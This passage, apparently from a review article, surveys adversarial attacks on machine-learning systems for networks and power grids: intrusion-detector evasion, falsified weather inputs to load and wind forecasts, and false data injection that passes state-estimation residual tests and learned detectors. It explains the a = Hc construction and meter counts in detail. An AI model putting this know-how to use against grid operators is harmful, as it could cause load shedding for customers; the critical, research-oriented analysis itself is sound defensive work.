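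The success rate in this work is the relative fall from the accuracy before the attack to the accuracy with the filter. For the diffusion attacks, it ranged from 7.81% to 49.76%. The abstract's headline figure, a success rate up to 29.93 points higher than that of the plain methods, matches the last pair of rows. In that test, the detector still classified 97.39% of the altered records correctly, but the filter lowered accuracy to 64.37%, presumably by discarding many of those records. An operator would have done better without the filter in that test, although it was very useful against plain FGSM. The filter also took 50 minutes to process 2,000 records, or 1.5 seconds each, which is too slow for a busy link.

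A second filter, called Artifact, did even worse. Its score for recognising altered UNSW-NB15 records, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.9985 under plain FGSM to 0.5021 under the diffusion version. The experiments are good evidence that filters which work against crude changes can fail against subtler ones, though they do little to show that real malicious traffic would get through.

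### Intrusion detection on the power grid

Mutua, Nadjm-Tehrani and Matoušek (2025), in *Penetrating the Power Grid*, criticise earlier work for giving the attacker unrealistic powers. Their attacker is an insider with administrator access who knows which features the detector uses but not which kind of model it is. The data came from a testbed with two generators and four relays, each controlling a circuit breaker, and half of the records were attacks. The researchers trained the defender's model on one half of the data and the attacker's surrogate on the other.

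The attacker used FGSM and the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), which alters the features that most influence the output. The table shows the accuracy of three detectors on a mix of the resulting records and normal ones.

| Detector | No attack | FGSM, budget 0.001 | FGSM, budget 0.05 | FGSM, budget 0.45 | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.73% | 82.67% | 78.43% | 68.02% | 64.16% |
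| XGBoost (decision trees built in sequence) | 94.64% | 92.36% | 88.04% | 72.03% | 70.90% |
| Naive Bayes (a simple probability model) | 57.42% | 55.32% | 52.89% | 32.05% | 29.34% |

The attacks transfer to models the attacker has not seen, but small changes did only modest harm. Naive Bayes was barely better than chance even before the attacks.

The claim to realism is harder to accept. Of the 128 features, 116 are electrical measurements such as voltage, current and frequency, and only 12 come from logs. The attacker therefore has to falsify readings from four measuring devices, which differs from disguising network traffic. In one example, the strongest JSMA setting raised the frequencies reported by the four relays from 59.984–59.988 Hz to 62.376–62.676 Hz. Mutua and colleagues take this as a sign that the undetected attack could damage the grid, because trouble can start above 60.3 Hz.

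However, a false reading does not change the real frequency, and a simple frequency-limit alarm would catch a reading of 62 Hz. Neighbouring points on a connected grid also normally have almost the same frequency, but even the mildest altered example had a spread of 0.4 Hz. The researchers report no test in which they sent the altered values through the testbed.

### Detectors that learn normal traffic

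An anomaly detector can learn from normal traffic alone. One common design is the autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and then rebuild it. It rebuilds unfamiliar traffic less accurately than the normal traffic it was trained on. The detector raises an alarm when the reconstruction error passes a threshold, so an attacker has to keep the error for malicious traffic below it.

In *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026) examined an existing attack called PANDA, which turns 235 packets into an image. Each row holds one packet's timing, addresses, ports and length as bits. FGSM then alters only the 32 timing bits in each row. The malicious traffic consisted of port scans, searches for running services, and ARP spoofing, in which a machine on a local network impersonates another.

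The altered images changed the reconstruction error as intended while they stayed in memory. When Bunzel and Siwakoti saved them as packets and read them back, the error returned almost to its original value. Packet times have to be whole microseconds and can't run backwards, and correcting the times to fit these rules undid much of the change. This is unusually direct evidence of the gap between feature space and problem space because it compares the same attack in both. However, it covers only a single-step attack, and an attack that allowed for the rounding during its search might do better.

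They also built two detectors for such tampering, which caught 99.7% and 98.6% of altered samples. The first was tested on images in memory that could not be sent over a network, and the second on saved packets that had mostly lost their ability to evade. In both tests, the attacker did not know the detectors existed.

Other attacks work on packets from the start. *PLAA* (2026) reports evasion of six intrusion detectors across five types of attack, and notes that longer gaps between packets help an attack go unnoticed but can slow it down considerably. A scan of all 65,536 ports on a machine takes about a minute at 1,000 ports a second and 18 hours at one port a second, which a patient intruder may accept. But a flood of traffic slowed by the same factor would no longer overload its target.

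The attacker also needs suitable data. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) points out that recent packet-level attacks that avoid querying the target still need a surrogate or a generator trained on traffic like the victim's. One of them, DiffuPac, mixes malicious packets with harmless ones and adjusts only the malicious ones until they blend in. Outsiders may struggle to obtain traffic like that of a particular substation or mobile core.

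### Missed attacks and wrongly blocked traffic

An intrusion detector can miss an attack, or it can flag legitimate traffic, which the operator may then block. Overall accuracy counts both kinds of error together. Suppose a network carries a million flows a day, of which 100 are malicious.

| Change in the detector | Effect on the network each day | Fall in accuracy on a test set that is half attacks |
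|---|---|---|
| Detects 70% of attacks instead of 99% | 29 more missed attacks | 14.5 points |
| Flags 1% of legitimate flows instead of 0.1% | About 9,000 more legitimate flows flagged | 0.45 points |

A balanced test set can therefore almost hide a problem that would affect thousands of customers. It also understates the rise in missed attacks when the attacker alters only the malicious half. If Mutua and colleagues altered only that half, XGBoost's 22.6-point fall at the largest FGSM budget means that the share of attacks it detected fell by about 45 points.

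Intruders can more easily make a detector miss their attacks than make it block legitimate traffic, because they control their own packets. To make someone else's traffic look malicious, an attacker would usually have to alter it in transit, for example from a compromised router. An attacker in that position could just drop the packets, although an automatic block might last longer and look like the operator's mistake. Kumar and colleagues warn that wrongly blocking traffic could amount to a denial-of-service attack, but their accuracy figures do not separate these errors from missed attacks.

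Anomaly detectors can block legitimate traffic even when nobody is attacking. The autoencoder in the PANDA tests flagged any traffic whose error was above the 95th percentile of errors on normal training traffic, so it would flag about one normal sample in twenty. An operator could hardly let a detector with that error rate block traffic automatically.

When a classifier sets traffic priorities, the effect of an evasion depends on which wrong label it assigns. A torrent labelled as a file transfer may gain nothing, while one labelled as a call could take capacity from real calls. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues focused on whether the classifier got the label wrong, while Wu and colleagues also measured how often it assigned the label the sender wanted. When Wu and colleagues tested their system in an unfamiliar network environment, with all 30 packets known in advance, the classifier mislabelled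 over 63% of flows and gave 48% the desired label.

### How much do the datasets explain?

Some of these models were probably easy to fool because they learned from poor data. The 2020 experiments used ISCXVPN2016, a public dataset that yielded only 5,460 usable flows, including 392 of email and 400 of torrent traffic. The test set had about 80 flows of each, so a single flow changed recall for its type by more than a percentage point. Just randomly changing the port numbers considerably lowered recall for chat, email and streaming in the classifier that read single packets with their ports. The classifier had apparently learned which ports the applications happened to use in the recordings.

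The mix of traffic in intrusion datasets is nothing like a live network's. The training part of UNSW-NB15 contains 119,341 attacks and 56,000 normal records, and its traffic came from a testbed with a commercial traffic generator. Kumar and colleagues took a balanced subset of 60,000 records from the 2.8 million in CICIDS2017. They found MANDA weaker than Artifact against plain gradient attacks on that dataset, the opposite of what the original MANDA work had found. They suggest that differences in data preparation or implementation may explain this, so small differences between published success rates mean little.

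Old data can't be the whole explanation, however. Wu and colleagues used datasets from 2021, 2024 and 2025, and still had a success rate of about 82% on both VPN and mobile traffic when their system knew all 30 packets. When it worked packet by packet, which is closer to what a real sender could do, the success rate was about six times higher on VPN traffic than on mobile traffic. An operator can't safely infer the risk on its own network from a success rate on somebody else's dataset.

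## How far can false inputs move a load or wind forecast?

In simulations, changing the temperature inputs by up to 4°F (2.2°C) gave a national load forecast an average error of about 10%. Changing the wind speed inputs by up to half a metre per second made a national wind forecast almost useless. The harm to customers depends mainly on how much spare generation the operator has running and how soon it notices the error.

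### From the weather feed to the power plants

*Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Tan and Zhang, 2019) reports the fullest test of this kind, which traced the effects of false temperatures from a weather feed through to the generators. Its forecasting models are small by current standards. Chen and Tan had also worked on the 2018 tests with voltage signals and an office building.

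An operator downloads tomorrow's temperatures from a weather service and enters them in its load forecaster. For unit commitment, the operator then looks for the cheapest set of generators for which, in every hour,

planned output = forecast load.

Each generator has a minimum and a maximum output, a minimum time on or off, and a ramp limit, which is the fastest it can raise or lower its output. The next day, in real-time dispatch, the operator sets each generator's output again so that

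output of the committed generators = true load.

The false temperatures affect only the forecast load, but the operator has to meet the true load with the generators it chose the day before. If those generators can't produce enough, the operator sheds load, which means cutting off some customers.

The evasion formula requires the right answer y, here tomorrow's load, which the attacker doesn't know. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) describes this as a general difficulty in attacking forecasts. The attacker in the 2019 work doesn't need y, because the attack pushes the forecast as far up or down as the budget allows.

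Chen and colleagues tried two black-box methods. In the surrogate attack, the attacker trains a surrogate on past load and weather, then uses small repeated steps, much as in PGD, to find temperatures that lower (or raise) its forecast. In the query attack, the attacker has no past records but can ask the real model for forecasts. To estimate the effect of one temperature, they request a forecast with that temperature slightly raised and another with it slightly lowered:

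gradient for temperature k ≈ [f(x + δeₖ) − f(x − δeₖ)] / 2δ.

Here δ is the small change and eₖ is a list of zeros with a 1 in position k. Each temperature takes two queries per step, so 24 hourly temperatures for five cities would take 240 queries per step. An attacker could conceivably make these queries to a company that sells load forecasting as a service, but outsiders could not normally query an operator's in-house model.

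### The Swiss simulation

The researchers used hourly Swiss load from January 2015 to May 2017 and day-ahead weather forecasts for major Swiss cities. They trained three kinds of neural network on 80% of the data. The table shows the mean absolute percentage error on the remaining 20% when the attacker could change each temperature by up to 4°F.

| Forecasting model | True weather feed | Surrogate attack | Query attack |
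|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
| Recurrent network, which reads the hours in sequence | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
| LSTM, a recurrent network with a longer memory | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

With temperature changes limited to 1°F, the recurrent network's forecast moved by more than 500 MW in some hours. With a 5°F limit, it moved by more than 1,200 MW. Load depends on temperature, so some of this movement is the correct response to a false input. The paper does not compare the attack with simply shifting every temperature by 4°F, which would have shown how much the attacker gained by choosing each change carefully.

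Chen and colleagues then used the lowered forecasts to schedule generators in a simulated power system for ten weeks. The surrogate attack led to load shedding on 19 of 70 days (27.14%) and the query attack on 22 (31.43%). The committed generators could not follow the true load within their ramp limits on 90.0% of days under the surrogate attack and 85.71% under the query attack. In one example, the false forecast led the operator to leave a 1,500 MW generator off, and the midday load then exceeded the combined capacity of the running generators.

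These rates describe the simulated system and are not a prediction for Switzerland. The system had seven generators with a total capacity of 11,900 MW, for a load that normally ranged from 6,500 to 9,500 MW. The operator held a reserve of only 3% of the forecast. In real time, it could use only the generators it had already committed. It never started a fast plant, imported power or revised the forecast during the day. Switzerland has a great deal of hydropower that can start within minutes, and strong links to its neighbours. The simulation also ignored the limits of power lines. Chen and colleagues plausibly expect that including those limits would make the effects more severe, but fast plants, imports and forecast revisions would make them less severe.

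The test also favoured the attacker, who knew which kind of network the operator used and trained the surrogate on exactly the same data as the target. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that less data, or different data, could weaken the attack. They do not report how many days had load shedding or ramp violations without the attack. With so few generators, some ramp violations might have happened anyway, so it is hard to say how many of the 60 or more affected days the attack caused.

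### Why a low forecast does more harm than a high one

Suppose the true load at the evening peak will be 9,000 MW, and the operator commits exactly the forecast plus 3%.

| Day-ahead forecast | Capacity committed | True load | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 MW (correct) | 9,270 MW | 9,000 MW | 270 MW to spare |
| 8,000 MW (too low) | 8,240 MW | 9,000 MW | 760 MW missing |
| 10,000 MW (too high) | 10,300 MW | 9,000 MW | 1,300 MW to spare |

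After the low forecast, the operator has to find 760 MW from fast-starting units, imports or an agreement with large customers to use less. If it revises the forecast in the morning, it may still have time to start a slower plant, though a large steam plant can take hours. It sheds load only if these measures fall short. After the high forecast, it can turn the extra generators down in minutes, but it still has to pay for fuel and start-ups it did not need.

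The harm in this example depends heavily on the size of the reserve. Operators commonly hold enough to replace their largest generator if it fails. If that generator produces 1,500 MW, the operator would commit 9,500 MW for the false forecast of 8,000 MW and could meet the true load with 500 MW to spare. But doing so would use up two thirds of the reserve, so a generator failure that evening could still lead to load shedding.

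Generators also add capacity in large blocks. The seven in the simulation averaged 1,700 MW each, so the operator usually had to commit more than the forecast plus the 3% reserve. This probably explains why load shedding occurred on fewer than a third of days, even though the average forecast error was three or four times the reserve.

When the attacker raised the forecasts instead, the extra cost on some days in the three weeks of test data was four to five times the normal hourly cost of about $72,000, or roughly a sixth to a fifth of a normal day's cost. The loss would be serious if it continued for weeks, but nobody would lose power.

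### Wind forecasts

Unlike a load forecast, a wind forecast is dangerous when it is too high. The operator commits other plants to cover the load that wind is not expected to supply, so too few of them will be running.

Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, used PGD to attack two kinds of model whose parameters they fully knew. The first was an LSTM that predicts a single wind farm's output from its last 12 hours of production and the wind speeds expected over the next 8 hours. They trained a separate copy for each of ten Australian farms. The second was a convolutional network (CNN), a type of model developed for images, which predicts wind power for the whole of Germany from weather maps of 100 by 85 points. The attacker could change wind speeds by about 0.5 m/s. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) as a share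 of installed capacity.

| Input | Germany, from weather maps | Single wind farm |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5.24% | 12.90% |
| Random noise, worst of 100 tries | 5.22% | 13.01% |
| PGD | 46.18% | 15.30% |

Random noise of the same size had almost no effect, so nearly all the damage to the German forecast came from how the attacker chose the changes rather than their size. This is stronger evidence of an adversarial weakness than the Swiss results. The researchers had also limited the changes in wind speed so that, on the power curve of a common German turbine, they should never alter real output by more than 10% of capacity. The single-farm forecast stayed within that range, but the error of the national forecast rose by about 41 percentage points.

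Germany had 63.9 GW of wind capacity in 2021, so an error of 46% would be about 29 GW. A planner would probably reject such a forecast at once. Heinrich and colleagues therefore also tested targeted attacks, which push the forecast towards a believable curve chosen by the attacker. They tried curves that rose, fell or stayed constant over eight hours, and a zigzag to see how freely they could steer the model. They scored robustness from 0 to 1, combining the loss of accuracy with how close the forecast came to the chosen curve. The national model scored 0.00 or 0.01 on all four curves, while the single-farm models averaged between 0.86 and 0.90. In one example, the attacker needed a budget 20 times as large, or roughly 10 m/s, to make a single-farm forecast closely match the chosen curve.

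Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the number of inputs explains the difference. The national model takes five hourly maps, or 42,500 wind speeds, for each prediction, so many small changes can add up. The difference may also arise because every input to the national model was open to attack, whereas the single-farm model also uses past production, which the attacker did not touch. The two tests used different countries and different kinds of network as well, so comparing them cannot separate these causes.

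The attack would also be difficult in practice, because someone would have to alter thousands of points on each map, in a pattern computed from the operator's own model. The researchers describe the altered maps as mostly inconspicuous, but they did not check whether the new wind speeds agreed with the pressure or temperature on the same map. They did not simulate how a false forecast would affect unit commitment either.

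### Restoring power after a blackout

Forecasts also matter when an operator restores a local network after a blackout, because it reconnects customers in stages and the available generators must match the load almost exactly at each stage. Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, simulated this process on a modified version of a standard 123-node test network, divided into four microgrids (small networks that can run on their own).

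The attacker alters the load forecaster's weather inputs from the last 72 hours, which have four features per hour, or 288 values in total. The attack ranks these values by gradient size and changes only the top few. The choice of values mattered more than the number changed. For full-service restaurants, the LSTM's squared error rose by 2.26 when the attack changed 10 values and by 3.98 when it changed 100, compared with 0.78 under an ordinary PGD attack.

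Chao and colleagues falsified the forecasts for seven points on the network, made a restoration plan from them, and checked whether the plan would work with the true loads.

| Microgrid | Fewest altered values that made the plan fail | Stage that failed | Share of its load left without power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None found | None | 0% |
| 2 | 6 | Third | 21.6% |
| 3 | 8 | Third | 1.2% |
| 4 | 4 | Second | 81.0% |

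The counts may be slightly too low, because the published algorithm reselects the most influential values at every step. An attack with a limit of four values can thus alter more than four in total.

A forecast error of only 0.8% caused the failure. In the second stage, the true load in microgrid 4 was 2,844 kW, 22 kW more than the forecast of 2,822 kW. Most generators connect through inverters that deliver a fixed amount of power, which the operator sets from the forecast. Only a few inverters can adjust to cover a mismatch, and after the first stage the simulation limits how far they can adjust in one step. A 21 kW mismatch in the first stage caused no problem because that limit did not yet apply.

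This makes the plan fragile, whether or not anyone attacks it. The study assumes an accurate forecast when there is no attack, but a forecaster with an ordinary error of 1% or 2% could easily be 22 kW out at the wrong moment. A real operator would probably also respond to a shortage by reconnecting fewer customers in that stage, so the 81% is better read as a failed plan than as a lasting blackout. The result still has practical value because the false forecasts did not change the order in which the plan closed switches and reconnected loads, so an engineer who compared that order with the one from an unaltered forecast would have found no difference.

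### Choosing when to attack

Altering every reading is riskier for an attacker than waiting for a good moment. In *INTARG*, Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) designed a white-box attack on forecasts that a model updates every minute. The attacker sees only recent data and alters fewer than 10% of time steps. The attacker calculates a prediction interval, the range in which the next value should fall with a given probability, and attacks when that interval is wider than about 90% of recent ones.

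An attack that alters inputs at selected times was tested on forecasts of electricity use in a French household and in 25 homes in Texas. It reportedly produced errors up to 2.42 times as high as those from an attack without selected timing. The published tables don't show how much it raised the error above that of a forecast from unaltered inputs, because they cover only the time steps under attack and give no error for those steps without it.

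That omission matters because the attack seems to choose moments when the forecast would have been poor anyway, and part of the higher error may come from that choice. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues treat a wide interval as a sign of confidence, but it normally means that the model is unsure, often because demand is about to jump. On the French household, the advantage over the other attack fell from 2.17 times to 1.08 times when the budget of one method tripled, as one would expect if difficult moments explained some of the difference.

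The idea that timing matters is sound, particularly for an attacker who wants to cause a shortage at the evening peak, but these tests give little evidence of how much good timing helps the attacker. They also cover one-minute forecasts for single homes, where an error has no noticeable effect on a power system unless the attacker can shift the forecasts for many homes in the same direction at once.

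### Pretrained forecasters

Since about 2023, companies and researchers have offered forecasting models that are trained on very large datasets and can predict a new series without further training. Some are adapted from language models, while others are trained on numerical series from the start. A small utility can use one instead of building its own. Attackers can inspect the parameters of a model that is free to download, but not those of a model available only as an online service. A supplier could also plant a backdoor in the model.

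Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, tested six time-series foundation models. The attacker altered past values of the series being forecast, such as recent demand, rather than a weather feed. The white-box attack was PGD. The black-box attack, SimBA, tries random changes and keeps those that move the forecast in the desired direction. The table shows the rise in error as a multiple of the error with unaltered inputs, so 1 means the error doubled.

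| Model | Electricity, white-box | Electricity, black-box | Solar power, white-box | Solar power, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 27.25 | 1.45 | 48.79 | 3.03 |
| TimeMoE | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 1.43 |
| Moirai | 0.31 | 0.06 | 1.05 | 0.72 |
| UniTS | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Chronos | Not tested | 0.05 | Not tested | 0.63 |
| TabPFN-TS | Not tested | 0.53 | Not tested | 1.64 |

TimesFM was by far the most vulnerable to the white-box attack, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model. UniTS barely changed under the black-box attack, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its training on several tasks at once. TimeMoE did worse under the black-box attack than under the white-box attack, even though the black-box attacker knew less. TimeMoE sends each input through only some of its parts, which may have made its gradients misleading and caused PGD to fail. Its low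 white-box scores are therefore weak evidence of robustness.

The figures from these tests average over several limits on how far the attacker could change the inputs. The largest limit let the attacker move every past value by as much as the variance of the series. For a series scaled to a variance of 1, that is one standard deviation, which an operator would probably notice. Forecasts were most sensitive to the newest values, which an operator has had the least time to check.

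A second set of tests found smaller effects. In *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2025) attacked three forecasting models, mainly to test a detector for altered inputs. The models were TimeGPT, a commercial service; TimeLLM, which is built on a language model; and a larger version of TimesFM. The attack was a black-box method that earlier researchers had designed for language-model forecasters. The table gives the mean absolute error on scaled data.

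| Model | Northern Illinois demand, honest | Under attack | Romanian demand, honest | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeGPT | 0.282 | 0.448 | 0.154 | 0.423 |
| TimeLLM | 0.480 | 0.555 | 0.403 | 0.534 |
| TimesFM | 0.257 | 0.425 | 0.208 | 0.397 |

The error rose by 16% to 175%, so these models are vulnerable even to an attacker who can only send queries. When Ma and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of TimesFM, PGD raised its error on the Illinois data to 0.665, about 2.6 times the error on unaltered inputs. That is far below the increases of 27 and 49 times the original error that Zhang and colleagues found. The two teams used different versions of the model, different data and different attack budgets, and Zhang and colleagues found the smaller version of TimesFM more vulnerable than the larger one. The very large figures are therefore a poor guide to what an operator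 should expect from another model, or even another version of TimesFM.

### Would a second weather supplier or a planner notice?

None of these experiments tested two obvious safeguards against the weather attacks: buying forecasts from several suppliers and having experienced staff look at the result. Chen and colleagues say their altered temperatures look similar enough to escape inspection, but they did not show them to planners or run them through a detector.

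A second supplier would help if the operator used it properly. Suppose three suppliers forecast 50°F, 51°F and 52°F for the same hour, and an attacker lowers the 52°F forecast to 48°F.

| How the operator uses the forecasts | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the attacked supplier | 52°F | 48°F | 4°F |
| Average of all three | 51°F | 49.7°F | 1.3°F |
| Middle value | 51°F | 50°F | 1°F |

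If the operator uses the middle of three suppliers' values, an attacker who controls one supplier cannot push the result outside the range of the two honest ones. But they often rely on the same public weather models, so data falsified before it reaches the suppliers could affect all three. Even a 1°F change moved the load forecast by over 500 MW in some hours of the Swiss tests. If the true load were 9,000 MW and the forecast 8,500 MW, a reserve of 3% of the forecast would leave the operator 245 MW short.

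Looking for disagreement between suppliers is harder. Genuine forecasts for the next day can differ by a few degrees, so an alarm set for a one-day gap of 4°F might often sound when nothing is wrong. Over several weeks, the operator can also compare each forecast with the temperature later recorded. An attacker who falsified the feed every day for ten weeks, as in the simulation, would therefore run a high risk of discovery, but if the attacker falsified it on only one cold evening, the operator would have no such record to check before the damage was done.

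A planner may well question a forecast of 8,000 MW if demand was 9,000 MW yesterday and the weather has hardly changed, because a few degrees can't easily explain an 11% drop. But the false feed also shows milder weather, which would partly explain the lower forecast, and comparison with the day before is less useful around a weekend or holiday. Comparing several forecasting models helps less if they all use the same false temperatures. A targeted change of 3% or 4% would be much harder to spot, and on a day with little reserve it might be enough to cause a shortage.

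These safeguards suit day-ahead planning best. An operator restoring power after a blackout has little time for review, and would not notice a difference of 22 kW even with more time. A second weather supplier does not protect pretrained models that use only past demand, so the operator would have to compare the demand readings with those from other meters.

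## Can the grid's fault diagnosis and false-data detectors be fooled?

In simulations, an attacker who knows a learned detector completely can hide false grid measurements from it almost every time, and very small changes to voltage signals can make a fault-diagnosis model mislabel most of the signals. These simulated attackers have far more access than someone who has broken into a single substation. Attackers who falsify grid measurements must also get past an older check that doesn't use machine learning.

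### The residual test

State estimation computes the grid's voltages and angles from redundant, noisy measurements. Researchers often use a simplified version, the DC model, which sets every voltage to its normal value and assumes that the voltage angles at the two ends of a line differ only slightly. The readings are then

z = Hx + e.

Here z is the list of readings, x is the state of the grid (its unknown voltage angles), and e is the measurement noise. The layout of the lines and their electrical properties determine the matrix H. The operator's software finds the estimate x̂ that best fits all the readings, giving more weight to the more accurate meters. It then computes the residual, z − Hx̂, which is the difference between the actual readings and those predicted from the estimate. It divides each entry by that meter's typical error, squares the results and adds them up. If the sum exceeds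 a threshold, at least one reading is probably bad.

Suppose two meters measure the flow on the same line, each with a typical error of 1 MW. The best estimate of the flow is the average of the two readings. With a threshold of 6.6, untampered readings would cause a false alarm about 1% of the time.

| Readings | Values (MW) | Estimate (MW) | Residuals (MW) | Sum of squares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
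| Honest | 100.4 and 99.6 | 100 | 0.4 and −0.4 | 0.32 | Passes |
| One raised by 10 | 110.4 and 99.6 | 105 | 5.4 and −5.4 | 58.3 | Fails |
| Both raised by 10 | 110.4 and 109.6 | 110 | 0.4 and −0.4 | 0.32 | Passes |

False data injection generalises the last row. The attacker picks an error c for the state and adds a = Hc to the readings. The estimate moves by exactly c, and the residual becomes

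(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂,

which is the same as before. The false readings are exactly what honest meters would show if the state were x + c, noise included. A test that only checks whether the readings agree can't detect them, however low the operator sets the threshold. Sayghe, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks*, trace the idea to a paper from 2009.

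An attacker who controls only some of the meters needs Hc to be zero at the rest. With m readings and n unknown angles, an attacker who controls any m − n + 1 readings can always find a nonzero c that works, because the other n − 1 readings impose only n − 1 conditions on the n entries of c. A standard test network with 14 buses (points where lines, generators and customers connect) can have 54 readings and 13 unknown angles, so any 42 readings are enough. An attacker who can choose which readings to control may need far fewer. Changing the angle of a bus that has only one line takes four false readings: the flow at each end of the line, and the net power entering the grid at each of the two buses it connects.

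The attacker also needs to know H, but Sayghe and colleagues describe several ways to approximate it from past readings. The more accurate AC model replaces Hx with a nonlinear function h(x). The undetectable change is then h(x̂ + c) − h(x̂), which depends on the current state of the grid as well as its layout.

Operators use the estimated state to dispatch generators and to check what would happen if a line failed. Suppose a line can safely carry 100 MW and is carrying 98 MW, but the false estimate is 80 MW. The operator could schedule another 15 MW over it, which would overload it by 13 MW. An attacker could also make a line look overloaded when it isn't, and the operator might then cut off customers unnecessarily.

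### Getting past a learned detector as well

Researchers added learned detectors to catch false data that passes the residual test. Because the readings agree with each other, such a detector can only check whether the state they describe is unusual. It is trained on examples of normal and falsified readings. In simulations, the falsified examples usually contain random errors in randomly chosen angles, which often imply a pattern of demand that would never occur on the grid. An attacker could instead choose c so that the falsified state resembles an ordinary evening. Sayghe and colleagues point out that some statistical detectors fail when an attacker replays old readings.

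An attacker facing both checks needs a further change d to the readings such that

f(z + a + d) = "normal", and the residual stays below the threshold.

Plain FGSM can meet the first condition but normally fails the second, because it moves every reading independently. In the two-meter example, it might raise one reading and lower the other. Attackers avoid this by searching over changes to the state. They set d = Hs, where s is a second error in the state, so the total false data is H(c + s) and the residual stays the same for every s. They then only have to fool the detector, and they can use its gradient to choose s.

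Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025), in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, tested this attack on simulated networks with 14, 30 and 118 buses. The attacker knew H and all the detector's parameters, and could falsify up to half of the angles. The attacker searched for the smallest s that made the detector output "normal", changing only angles that were already being falsified, and so needed no access to extra meters. The researchers tried four fixed defences, two of them forms of adversarial training, and let the attacker adapt to each. The defended detectors caught none of the attacks on any of the three networks, although they classified 89.5% to 98.9% of normal readings and ordinary false data correctly. Detectors that the operator regularly replaced did much better, because the attacker had worked from an out-of-date copy.

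A detection rate of zero overstates the harm, because s can cancel part of c. If s were equal to −c, the readings would be correct again and a good detector would rightly pass them. Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor measured how much of the original false data survived, and found that the attacker had to weaken or alter larger attacks more to hide them. Their detector checked each set of readings on its own. An operator could also compare each set with the one before, which might reveal a sudden jump in the estimated angles unless the attacker introduced the change slowly.

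In *LESSON*, Tian, Shen and colleagues (2024) addressed the cancellation problem in the hardest versions of their attack, which had to leave the intended error c unchanged. They targeted a neural network that identifies which meters have been falsified, rather than only detecting an attack. Without an evasion attempt, it correctly labelled 99.1% to 99.6% of individual meters on the same three test networks. The attacker again had full knowledge and used the DC model.

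In the easiest version, the attacker had to hide only the meters falsified at the start and could change the intended error. In the hardest, the attacker had to make every meter look normal and preserve the intended error. With small initial errors, all versions succeeded every time on the 118-bus network. On the two smaller networks, the hardest version succeeded more than 60% of the time, and most of the others almost always succeeded. Having to preserve the intended error reduced the success rate more than having to hide every meter did. Like the national wind forecast, the larger network was easier to attack, probably because the attacker had more readings and more spare angles. Success rates fell as the initial error grew.

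These results, the best for the attacker, depend on very wide access. Both studies let the attacker falsify up to half of the angles, which requires changing far more than half of the meter readings. Changing the angle at either end of a line normally changes the flow on it, so if the attacker picks half the buses at random, about three quarters of the flow readings have to change, or roughly 280 of the 372 on the 118-bus network. Tian and colleagues also allowed the attacker further meters. Someone who can rewrite so many readings at once has probably reached the control centre's own systems, where there may be simpler ways to cause harm.

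The *LESSON* attack could also change each angle by up to 1 radian (57°) to evade the detector. The DC model is accurate only when the angles at the two ends of a line are close, so an attack that used much of this allowance might fail against an AC estimator. Tian and colleagues expect AC estimators to have similar weaknesses but did not test any. Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor ran AC simulations, but with an approximation that holds only for small changes.

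Newer attacks try to do without H. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) describes generators that learn from past readings to produce false ones that pass the residual test, on networks of up to 118 buses. Many of these generators still need live readings or information about the current state. The paper examines whether such attacks leave a statistical trace, and its title suggests that the false readings contain too little noise. Real readings never fit any state perfectly, so two meters that both show exactly 110.0 MW hour after hour would be suspicious. An ordinary residual test would miss this because it raises an alarm only when the residual is too large. However, checking for missing noise would not expose an attacker who adds Hc to genuine readings, because their noise remains.

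### Fault zones and fault types

The attacks on fault diagnosis models did not have to pass a residual test. In *Machine-learned Adversarial Attacks against Fault Prediction Systems in Smart Electrical Grids*, Ardito, Deldjoo and colleagues (2022) attacked small neural networks that identified a fault's zone, its type, or both. They simulated eleven types of short circuit, such as one phase touching the ground or two phases touching each other, across four zones of a standard 13-node distribution network with a wind turbine and solar panels. For each signal, software computed 48 features from 10 milliseconds of healthy voltage and 10 milliseconds of faulty voltage.

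The table shows accuracy when the attacker could change each feature by up to 0.04 and any wrong label counted as a success. The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats small FGSM steps, much like PGD. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. In the last row, the figures under attack are calculated from the relative falls in accuracy that the paper reports.

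| What the model names | Guessing | No attack | FGSM | BIM | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zone | 25% | 71.3% | 16.6% | 16.0% | 28.1% |
| Fault type | 9% | 45.7% | 9% | 5% | 16% |
| Zone and type together | 2% | 45.4% | 10% | 3% | 14% |

Random changes of the same size reduced accuracy much less, so the drops came mainly from the attacker's choice of direction. Even without an attack, though, the zone model was wrong about nearly three faults in ten, and the type model was wrong more than half the time, so the results are weak evidence of how a more accurate model would respond.

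The attacker also edited the 48 features rather than the voltages. The features include both a signal's energy and its norm, and the energy is normally the square of the norm, so the altered values may not match any real voltage signal. The paper does not give the scaling of the features, so a change of 0.04 cannot be converted into volts.

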